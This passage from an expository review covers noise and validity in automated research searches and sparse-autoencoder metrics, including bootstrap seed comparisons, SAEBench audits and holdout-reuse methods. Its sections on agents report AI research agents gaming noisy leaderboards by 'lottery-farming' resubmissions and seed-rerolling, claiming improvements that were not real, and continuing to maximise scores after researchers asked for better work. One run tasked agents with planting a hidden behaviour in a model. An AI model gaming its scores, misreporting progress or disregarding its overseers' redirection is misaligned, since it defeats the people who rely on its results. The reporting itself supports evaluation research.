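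The validation error fell sharply early in the search. Kramár and colleagues attributed much of this drop to "climbing randomness", meaning that the search kept seeds that happened to do better on the particular mixture of errors AlphaEvolve was minimising. Performance improved less on test data than on validation data. To reduce the problem, the team trained each candidate from several seeds before scoring it. They also simulated a simplified version of the search, with one distribution for real improvements and another for measurement noise, to decide whether less noisy scores were worth the extra compute.

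The search still produced a better probe. On test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.87% for the early AlphaEvolve design and 2.53% for the final one. The simple early design accounts for two thirds of the gain, and the more complicated later additions account for the rest. The final probe missed 4.8% of the attacks in long prompts.

The final test was not entirely independent of the search, because AlphaEvolve's validation score included some long-context data that the researchers otherwise kept for evaluation. Long prompts are where the probe improved most. The search also made the probe worse at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards and were not part of AlphaEvolve's objective. The attention probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks in the test data, while the early AlphaEvolve design missed 42% and the final one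 missed 11%.

Kramár and colleagues also tried the architectures on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using twelve public datasets on topics such as ethics and news. The final AlphaEvolve design had a median AUROC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) of 0.9833, and the plain attention probe had 0.9834. The researchers take the design's strong performance as a sign that the leaked data did not distort their results much. But those datasets have no shift from short prompts to long ones, so these results cannot confirm the main gain. Better support comes from a probe the researchers designed themselves, which averages scores within short windows of text and takes the highest average. After training on short prompts, it missed only 3.0% of the attacks in long ones. Since two different designs solved the problem by avoiding an average over the whole prompt, it is more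 believable that such averaging was the cause.

### Comparing methods by their best of a hundred seeds

Kramár and colleagues trained every probe from 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. Picking a seed is itself a small search, so a fair comparison of two architectures has to allow for luck in that step. The researchers asked how often architecture A would have a lower test loss than architecture B if a team trained 100 seeds of each and picked the best of each on validation data.

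Training thousands of new batches of 100 would answer this directly but cost too much. They used a bootstrap, which imitates new batches by drawing repeatedly from the seeds already trained:

1. Draw 100 seeds at random from A's 100 trained seeds, allowing the same seed to come up more than once.
2. Find the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
3. Repeat this many times, then do the same for B.
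4. Count how often a test loss recorded for A is lower than one recorded for B.

The AlphaEvolve probe beat both linear baselines in every bootstrap draw and the attention probe in more than 96% of draws. The researchers' own windowed probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6%. When these two leading probes were compared with each other, one beat the other in 51% of draws, which is close to chance. AlphaEvolve's probe had the lower test error, 2.53% compared with 2.64%, but the bootstrap results don't support ranking it higher.

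The bootstrap comparison depends mostly on the test losses of about three seeds per architecture. Each sample draws 100 times with replacement from 100 seeds, so the seed with the best validation loss appears in 63% of samples, and at least one of the best three appears in 95%. Kramár and colleagues ran into this when calculating error bars and smoothed the data to stop the same seed from being picked repeatedly. The bootstrap also treats the test prompts as fixed. Some categories had only a few hundred prompts (320 for attacks spread over several turns of conversation), so different prompts could change the ranking too. The researchers describe all their leading probes as significantly better than every baseline, but one variant beat the attention probe in just over 91% of samples, short of the usual 95%.

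Keeping the best seed helped less than changing the architecture. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed reduced test loss by 0.003 for the median architecture and by 0.008 on average. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039, from 0.064 to 0.025. (An appendix gives 0.027 as the lowest median-seed loss for any architecture, which hardly changes the comparison.) The researchers conclude that architectures deserve more effort than seeds.

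That advice holds for choosing between a linear probe and a modern one, but is less useful for choosing among good designs. The four best architectures had median test losses between 0.027 and 0.031, so the gaps between them were about as large as the gain from a lucky seed. Once a search has found the right family of designs, most of the differences left to compare will be about that small.

### Agents with unlimited access to the score

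The Gemini researchers kept most of their test data away from the search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, did the opposite. They worked on an alignment problem and not an interpretability one: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker model, as might happen if people had to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

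gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of preferences between chat answers and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and scored 0.97. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

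The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Capping submissions stopped this behaviour only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

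The score of 0.97 therefore includes an unknown amount of luck and overfitting. Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on new datasets for checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could retune settings but not change the methods. The best method worked on both, so its improvement was not entirely due to luck or overfitting. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relies on the strong model's guesses before training, and those were much worse for code.

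Wen and colleagues also tried another of the agents' methods at production scale, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's own training system. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and adjusts the labels to match. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original search, but in the production test its best version gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's judgments well enough, so the method may still work there.

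The instructions agents receive can make overfitting much worse. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Claude-based research agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Anthropic's agents worked under different conditions, so we can't use this rate to estimate how inflated the 0.97 was.

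In August 2026, Anthropic described a later set of agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that try to fix one alignment failure at a time by improving scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers reject any method that significantly lowers the model's scores on three tests of general ability. This rules out methods that work by damaging the model, but a method that scored best by luck could still pass.

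### How agents read noisy results

In all these searches, the agent decides what each result means before choosing the next experiment. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 119 agent runs to see how well agents interpret their results. A language model extracted the agents' claims, quoting the log for each one, and a program checked that the quotes appeared in the log. On two kinds of task, the logs also recorded the real outcome of each experiment, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's verdict.

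Agents searched for improvements in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and in the design of computer chips. An improvement counted as real if it beat the best result so far in the same run.

| Agent's verdict | Real improvements, speedrun | Real improvements, chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict given | 3% | 31% |

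On the speedrun, results the agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than other results were, but five out of six such claims were still wrong. Shi and colleagues explain that running the same configuration twice changed the loss by more than most changes to the configuration did. On chip design, an experiment the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it made no claim about.

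The standard is strict. An agent might reasonably call a result an improvement because it beat the version it started from, even if an earlier version had done better. This could explain some of the false claims, but the agents also acted on them. On the speedrun, later experiments built on 91% of the results that agents called improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a claimed improvement that was not real.

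*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating research agents, calls this problem champion pollution. All the agents build on the best program so far, the champion, so one false win affects every later comparison. The system tries to prevent this with a rule based on σ, the standard deviation of the training-seed noise. It accepts any gain larger than 2σ immediately. If the gain is positive but smaller, it reruns the candidate with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the champion.

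This rule only about halves the chance that a new candidate replaces an equally good champion, assuming the champion's recorded score is accurate and the noise is normal. The candidate has a 2% chance of passing at once and a 48% chance of getting a second run, which it passes half the time. It therefore replaces the champion 26% of the time, compared with 50% if the system accepted any higher score. If the champion's recorded score is too high by one σ, the chance falls to about 3%, but candidates that really are better are also less likely to replace the champion.

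### Resubmitting the same work

Agents sometimes notice that a score is noisy and take advantage of it. Also in August 2026, an alignment research team published an account of three automated runs in which four to six Claude agents submitted work to a shared leaderboard. In one run, an agent decided that the score was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, which the team called "lottery-farming".

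In another run, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post, which a language model graded. They soon worked out that the grades were noisy. All of them eventually submitted the same text repeatedly, hoping for a new high score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. When the researchers stepped in to ask for better research, the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model had similar results.

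Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, even when all the scores are for the same post. The best of 50 grades will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the post's average, so the leaderboard shows steady progress even though the post hasn't changed.

Telling the agent about a hidden test does not reliably prevent this. One researcher asked Claude to write a program that redraws images with polygons, told it the true goal was to do well on unseen images, and required 20 submissions to a validation set. Claude's last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds. Shi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a benchmark for training small language models. The two GPT models they studied rarely broke the benchmark's rules, but in three of the four cases where they did, the model reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

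The researchers judged the remaining run in the August account by far the most successful of the three. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour that would survive further training of the model, and they quickly reached the maximum score. With nothing more to gain on the leaderboard, they devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. A repeat of the run went roughly the same way. Two runs of one task are not much evidence, but they suggest that the scoring contributed to the bad behaviour elsewhere.

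### What the searches share and where they differ

The searches were best at finding large differences between kinds of method. A much bigger search outside interpretability had the same result. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two AI agents looked for ways to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Differences in architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and all of the top 100 experiments used the same pretrained video model. But the best configuration beat the second-best by only 0.004 on a validation set of 150 videos, far too few to tell them apart. The sudden jumps in the best score came from fixing bugs, not from new ideas.

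Agents also tend to narrow their searches too early. Chanin had to push Claude to try something completely different, because it kept building on the first ideas that seemed to work. Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon converged on a few approaches unless each one started with its own research direction. Separate directions led to faster progress and a higher final score. In the runs that Shi and colleagues studied, fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the chip-design experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. Narrow searches are also more prone to false discoveries, because variants of one idea differ little in true quality.

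The scores in these searches were misleading for different reasons, so they need different corrections. On the speedrun and in the Gemini search, much of the error came from differences between seeds, and more runs per candidate would reduce it. The score for Claude's SAE was already precise but came from a single synthetic model, so extra seeds would help little. In the weak-to-strong search, the agents had used the test set so often that only new data could measure what they had achieved.

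None of the three method searches produced a clear gain when the researchers moved to a different model. Chanin's tests on language models were inconclusive, AlphaEvolve's probe only tied with the attention probe on Gemma, and the weak-to-strong method's gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was within the noise. These tests were limited, and the Gemma datasets did not include the long prompts for which AlphaEvolve's probe was better. The gains may still carry over, but so far the evidence for them comes mainly from the models on which the agents found them.

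## Measuring how noisy and how valid the score is

Before its first trial, while a bad score is still easy to replace, a team can check whether its score is too noisy or measures the wrong thing. Repeated runs of the same design show how much the score varies. Tests on SAEs of known quality, including deliberately broken ones, show whether a higher score means a better SAE.

### Where the noise comes from

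A team can isolate each source of variation by changing it while holding the others fixed.

| Source of variation | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | Score one trained SAE several times with different seeds |
| Training seed | Train the baseline from several seeds and score each copy |
| Checkpoint | Score several snapshots from the later part of one training run |
| Choice of datasets | Redraw the benchmark's datasets with replacement and recompute the average |
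| Judge model | Keep the latents and texts fixed and change the language model that describes or judges them |

The first two sources affect every comparison of designs. If a team trains a candidate from T seeds and scores each copy E times, the variance of the average score is

σ²(training) / T + σ²(evaluation) / (T × E)

Scoring the same SAE again reduces only the second term, the scoring noise. On one SAEBench metric, sparse probing with a single latent, Chanin scored a fixed SAE with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.009. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported 0.026 over three seeds for an SAE on the same layer of the same language model. The two SAEs differed in design, and three seeds give only a rough estimate. But if both figures hold, averaging ten scores of one SAE lowers the noise only from 0.026 to 0.025, while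 training four copies and averaging one score from each halves it to 0.013.

The simplest way to estimate s for a search is to train the baseline several times, score each copy with a fresh evaluation seed, and take the standard deviation of the scores. This includes noise from both training and evaluation.

A score can rise and fall between checkpoints of one run. A search that keeps each candidate's best checkpoint adds another round of selection among noisy scores.

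Resampling the datasets shows how much they affect the result, which new seeds cannot show because every run uses the same datasets. Methods other than SAEs are also sensitive to the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied resampling to circuit discovery, which looks for the small set of connections in a model that produces a given behaviour. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one and repeated the whole analysis on each. Separately, they varied choices of method, such as how to average a connection's importance over inputs. Both kinds of change often led to very different circuits. Part of the instability came from the models themselves, because even an exact measurement of one connection's effect varied widely from input to input.

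### Six SAEBench metrics under repetition

Chanin's May 2026 audit covers the six SAEBench metrics that aim to measure an SAE's overall quality:

- Sparse probing picks the k latents most closely related to a concept, such as French text, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone. It uses five datasets.
- sae-probes runs the same kind of test on 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully.
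- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and measures how much more accuracy it loses than the classifiers for other professions.
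- Automated interpretability (autointerp) has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description which texts activate it.
- RAVEL edits latents to change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in. Its "cause" score measures whether that attribute changes, its "isolation" score whether the others stay the same, and its "disentangle" score is the average of the two.

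To measure reseed noise, Chanin took a public SAE with 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran every metric on it five times with different seeds. In the table, s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Score | Mean | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
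| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

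TPP fares worst because, at its standard setting of N = 10, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself. An SAE could double its score, and the increase still would not be good evidence of an improvement.

The less noisy metrics are stable for different reasons. sae-probes averages over many more datasets than ordinary sparse probing, which by itself should cut independent noise by a factor of almost five. In RAVEL's disentangle score, the errors in the two halves, cause and isolation, nearly cancel. Each half has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, but the standard deviation of their average is 0.001. For autointerp, Chanin also described the same 1,000 latents in every run. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that the random choice of latents contributed more noise than the language models did. On three other SAEs, it fell less or not at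 all.

### The smallest difference worth believing

Suppose a team scores two SAEs once each. If the metric's true standard deviation is σ, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If the team knew σ exactly, a difference would be significant at the 5% level once it exceeded 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

But s is an estimate from five runs, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6s to 2.9s. The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78:

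minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

If the team scores each SAE with S seeds and compares the averages, the formula becomes

minimum reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

where s now comes from the runs on both SAEs together and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five. (The paper's text states 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its own formula.) If s stays at 0.008 for SCR with N = 10, the minimum falls from 0.031 to 0.018 with three seeds and 0.012 with five.

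Each of these thresholds applies only to the SAE on which s was measured. Chanin warns that reseed noise varies up to about twofold between SAEs, but the audit's full results show much larger differences. For SCR with N = 500, s is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. A team should therefore measure s on its own baseline instead of using the published value.

The thresholds also account only for evaluation noise. A difference that exceeds them can show that one trained SAE outscores another, but not that its design is better, since retraining either SAE might reverse the order. With a total standard deviation of 0.026 for single-latent sparse probing, two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.072, twice the figure in the table. All of these thresholds assume one comparison chosen in advance, so the best of a hundred candidates needs a larger difference.

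### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin tested whether the metrics could separate the kind of small variants that a search usually compares. The test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, the number of inner sizes (from one to four) sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and scored nine later snapshots of every run, giving 108 measurements per metric. The analysis then split the variance of each score into three parts:

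V(variant) = the variance of the four variants' average scores

V(seed) = the average variance between training seeds of the same variant

V(snapshot) = the average variance between snapshots of the same run

The useful quantity is the first part's share of the total. In simulations of pure noise, that share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin treated any share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric could distinguish the variants.

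Only 7 of 34 scores passed. Four of the seven measure basic properties such as reconstruction error and the fraction of latents that ever activate. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. The variant accounted for 9% of the variance in SCR with N = 10. In single-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% and the training seed for 71%.

RAVEL disentangle probably doesn't belong on the list. The simulation treated the nine snapshots of a run as independent, but they share the effects of the same training seed. If each training run counts as one observation, chance would produce RAVEL's result roughly one time in ten. The two sae-probes scores still pass this stricter test. The method can also be too harsh, because it counts steady improvement during training as noise.

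On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, the best variant was different for each training seed. Chanin points out that this count is no higher than chance would give; choosing winners at random would produce about 13 such scores. A team that ran the comparison once on one of these scores would see a clear winner, but which variant won would depend on the seed.

Even the repeatable scores ranked the variants differently. Reconstruction error ranked the variant with one inner size first on every seed, while sae-probes at k = 5 always ranked the one with two first, so running more seeds would not show which is better.

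The metrics did better on a second set of four SAEs with deliberately large differences, which used BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, each with k at 50 and 100. Chanin divided the spread between these SAEs by the jitter between snapshots and got about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for autointerp and 0.7 for RAVEL's isolation score. Choosing a winner by RAVEL's isolation score from one snapshot would therefore be close to guessing. The metrics' rankings of these four SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants.

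### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

A correction for the number of trials limits how often luck alone produces a reported gain. It does not help when the score really improves but measures the wrong thing. In that case, a larger search makes the problem worse, because it finds designs that exploit the score's error more fully.

To test the metrics against known answers, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic model from SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels. Chanin then ranked the SAEs by synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and compared each ranking with the ranking by true quality, which is the average cosine similarity between an SAE's directions and the features they match best. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

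| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row uses concepts that combine two or three features. At N = 500, SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower. A search that maximised SCR at that setting would probably select an SAE that recovers the true features worse than an average candidate.

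Chanin built an "oracle" SAE directly from the true features, with exactly correct activations, yet it scored lower on SCR at N = 10 than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A search using this metric could therefore replace the best possible SAE with a worse one and record the change as progress. SCR looks acceptable at this setting when only the trained SAEs are compared.

TPP at N = 10 had no relationship with the quality of the SAE's directions, and its correlation with the other measure of true quality, the F1 score, was −0.69. Sparse probing has a milder problem, which is that its score reaches a ceiling and then cannot guide further improvement. On single features with k = 16, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their true similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

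Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 when there is no relationship.

A score can also be checked without knowing the true features, by tracking it during training. More training should normally improve an SAE, so a good score should rise. TPP fell during training on all four of the very different SAEs whenever N was 50 or more. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even at N = 10.

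### Broken SAEs as controls

A team can also break a working SAE on purpose and see whether the score drops. Chanin made two such controls from a public SAE with 16,000 latents. In the first, Chanin shuffled the decoder's rows, so each latent activated on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The second had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

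| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp, because all three use only the latents' activations. An agent told to maximise sae-probes could therefore ruin the decoder without lowering its score. The random SAE scored about 0.745 on both probing metrics, so a score of 0.80 is only about 0.055 better than random.

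SCR and TPP passed both controls but failed the tests against true features. These controls catch gross failures, but a metric that can detect a broken SAE may still rank working ones badly.

Korznikov and colleagues used a more demanding control, training SAEs normally except that one part had to stay at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions never changed. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each latent never changed. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. "Causal editing" is the RAVEL disentangle score.

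| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on autointerp, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual metrics therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

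It is too strong to say that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAE. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, a frozen decoder for probing and a soft-frozen one for editing, which gives the baselines a small selection advantage. Across two language models and several baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons do not show that the SAE and the baselines performed equally well.

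The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can move during training. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so this movement does not explain most of the baseline's performance.

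The small gaps are a serious problem for anyone running a search. Learning the directions instead of leaving them random raised the single-latent sparse probing score by 0.029, about one standard deviation over seeds (0.026). A better sparsity penalty is a less fundamental change, so its effect will be very hard to detect. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new architecture, with the same data and settings, and comparing the gaps on each metric over several seeds.

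### Scores that depend on language-model judges

Autointerp scores depend on many choices besides the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues changed those choices one at a time on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They tried four collections of text, five random draws of example texts, two models for writing the descriptions and three rewordings of each description. For comparison, they also tried three SAE architectures. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

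They scored descriptions in four ways. In "simulation", the judge predicts how strongly a latent will activate, and in "detection", it predicts which texts activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the judge decides whether the highlighted words fit the description. "Purity" measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. On all four, the evaluation choices together accounted for more variance than the architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples contributed 59% of the variance and the architecture less than 7%. The architecture's share never exceeded 11% on any measure.

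The researchers also measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time. When only the draw of examples changed, the correlation was at most 0.35 for every metric and about zero for simulation. The ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random picks would, except on fuzzing. Scores were much more repeatable when only the wording of the descriptions changed, with values of 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation on the two models.

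These results are compatible with the small reseed noise that Chanin found for autointerp, because Chanin averaged over 1,000 latents and errors in individual scores largely cancel in such an average. For the same reason, van der Ben and colleagues' results do not rule out comparing architectures. On simulation, their Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations, which is at least three standard errors with 100 or more latents per SAE. But the same two SAEs were practically tied on fuzzing.

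Comparisons between papers are much less safe. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 when only the text collection changed. A team should therefore fix every step of the evaluation, run its own baseline the same way, and avoid selecting individual latents based on one draw. As a minimum check, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. That rule makes sense for choosing latents but is stricter than necessary for comparing averages.

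Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that a few latents contribute a disproportionate share of the total activation. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An average that gives tens of thousands of latents equal weight will barely change if the ten most important ones get worse.

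Agreement with an established score does not by itself show that a new score is valid. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) proposed an interpretability score that needs no language-model judge, and treated SAEBench's scores as the ground truth. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.55 to 0.71 after they added a penalty for the number of active latents and tuned its weight on the same SAEs. This tuning makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would be on new SAEs. More importantly, a score built to agree with SAEBench will tend to have the same errors.

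### Choosing a score for the search

A score is fit to guide a search if its minimum reliable difference, including training-seed noise, is smaller than the smallest improvement the team cares about. It should also rise during training, be clearly lower for random and broken SAEs, and rank SAEs correctly where the true features are known. A team should choose the score and its settings before the search starts, because trying several and keeping the one that gives the best results adds another round of selection.

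Among the SAEBench metrics, sae-probes at k = 5 comes closest to suiting a search over many trials. It has little reseed noise, it distinguished the similar Matryoshka variants, and it takes only 5 to 15 minutes per SAE on an H100 once the activations are saved. It does not test the decoder, so the search should also limit how much reconstruction error can increase. RAVEL disentangle is a sensible second check on finalists. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. There may be no suitable metric yet for very small changes to a good SAE, in which case the team should look for larger gains or find a way to reduce the noise.

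The audit's evidence for sae-probes has limits. The synthetic test covered ordinary sparse probing, so its result applies to sae-probes only by analogy, and nobody can run that test on autointerp or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model. All the comparisons between trained SAEs used one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The four similar variants had three training seeds each and may still have been improving when training stopped, while the four very different SAEs had one seed each. However, Chanin checked reseed noise on three model families. That check used about 40 GPU-hours and $30 in language-model judge fees, so other teams should be able to repeat at least that part on their own SAEs.

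## Using a holdout set many times without overfitting to it

After choosing a score, a team has to decide how often to check candidates against held-back data during the search. Hu and Tang's select-then-confirm loops held back half of the items, but scores were still inflated because every round reused the same half. How much reuse is safe depends on how many independent units the holdout contains and how much information each check feeds back into the search.

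### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a team measures a probe's accuracy on n holdout examples drawn independently from the population it cares about. If the team chose the probe without using those examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With k probes, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Statisticians call this step a union bound. Setting the total chance of failure to δ and solving for ε gives

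ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, the team knows the accuracy of one probe to within 2.5 points, or the accuracies of 2,500 probes simultaneously to within 4.4 points. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of probes, k, only through log k. Since the 4.4-point margin applies to every probe, it also applies to the one with the highest score.

Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that this argument requires all the candidates to be fixed independently of the holdout. A search that uses earlier holdout scores to choose its next candidate breaks that condition.

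### How adaptive choice breaks the guarantee

Freedman's paradox is the classic demonstration that reusing data can produce false discoveries. In a 1983 simulation, the statistician David Freedman kept only the variables that correlated significantly with an outcome, then fit a regression to them on the same data. The regression appeared to find significant variables even though none was related to the outcome.

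*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who overfits to a holdout set by using it to select attributes. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels assigned at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept an attribute only if it correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, by at least one standard deviation on each. The analyst then built a classifier by adding up 500 of these attributes, each with the sign of its correlation. The classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set.

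The 13 points come from many small chance correlations added together. About 5% of useless attributes pass both checks by chance, which is roughly 500 out of 10,000. Each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, which alone would raise holdout accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding 500 of them multiplies this accidental signal by 500 but the random variation by only √500, or about 22. The total is then shifted towards the correct label by 0.34 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 63%.

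Blum and Hardt describe an even simpler attack on a leaderboard. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. By the same kind of calculation, 2,500 random submissions to a holdout of 3,000 examples would produce a vote that scores about 70%, although its true accuracy is 50%. The union bound on the error was only 4.4 points for 2,500 fixed candidates, but the vote is off by about 20 because it was built from their scores. In general, the possible error grows like √(k/n) when candidates depend on earlier scores and like √(ln k / n) when they do not.

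Research agents seldom do this deliberately, but an agent follows the same procedure when it tries many small changes separately and merges all the ones that raised the holdout score into a final design.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls all access to the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely and asks Thresholdout to check particular averages, such as the fraction of examples a classifier gets right. Before the analysis begins, someone sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each query, Thresholdout works as follows:

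1. It computes the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between them with T plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

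The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a database while revealing very little about any one person in it. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single holdout example, which makes it hard to fit a classifier to chance patterns in the sample.

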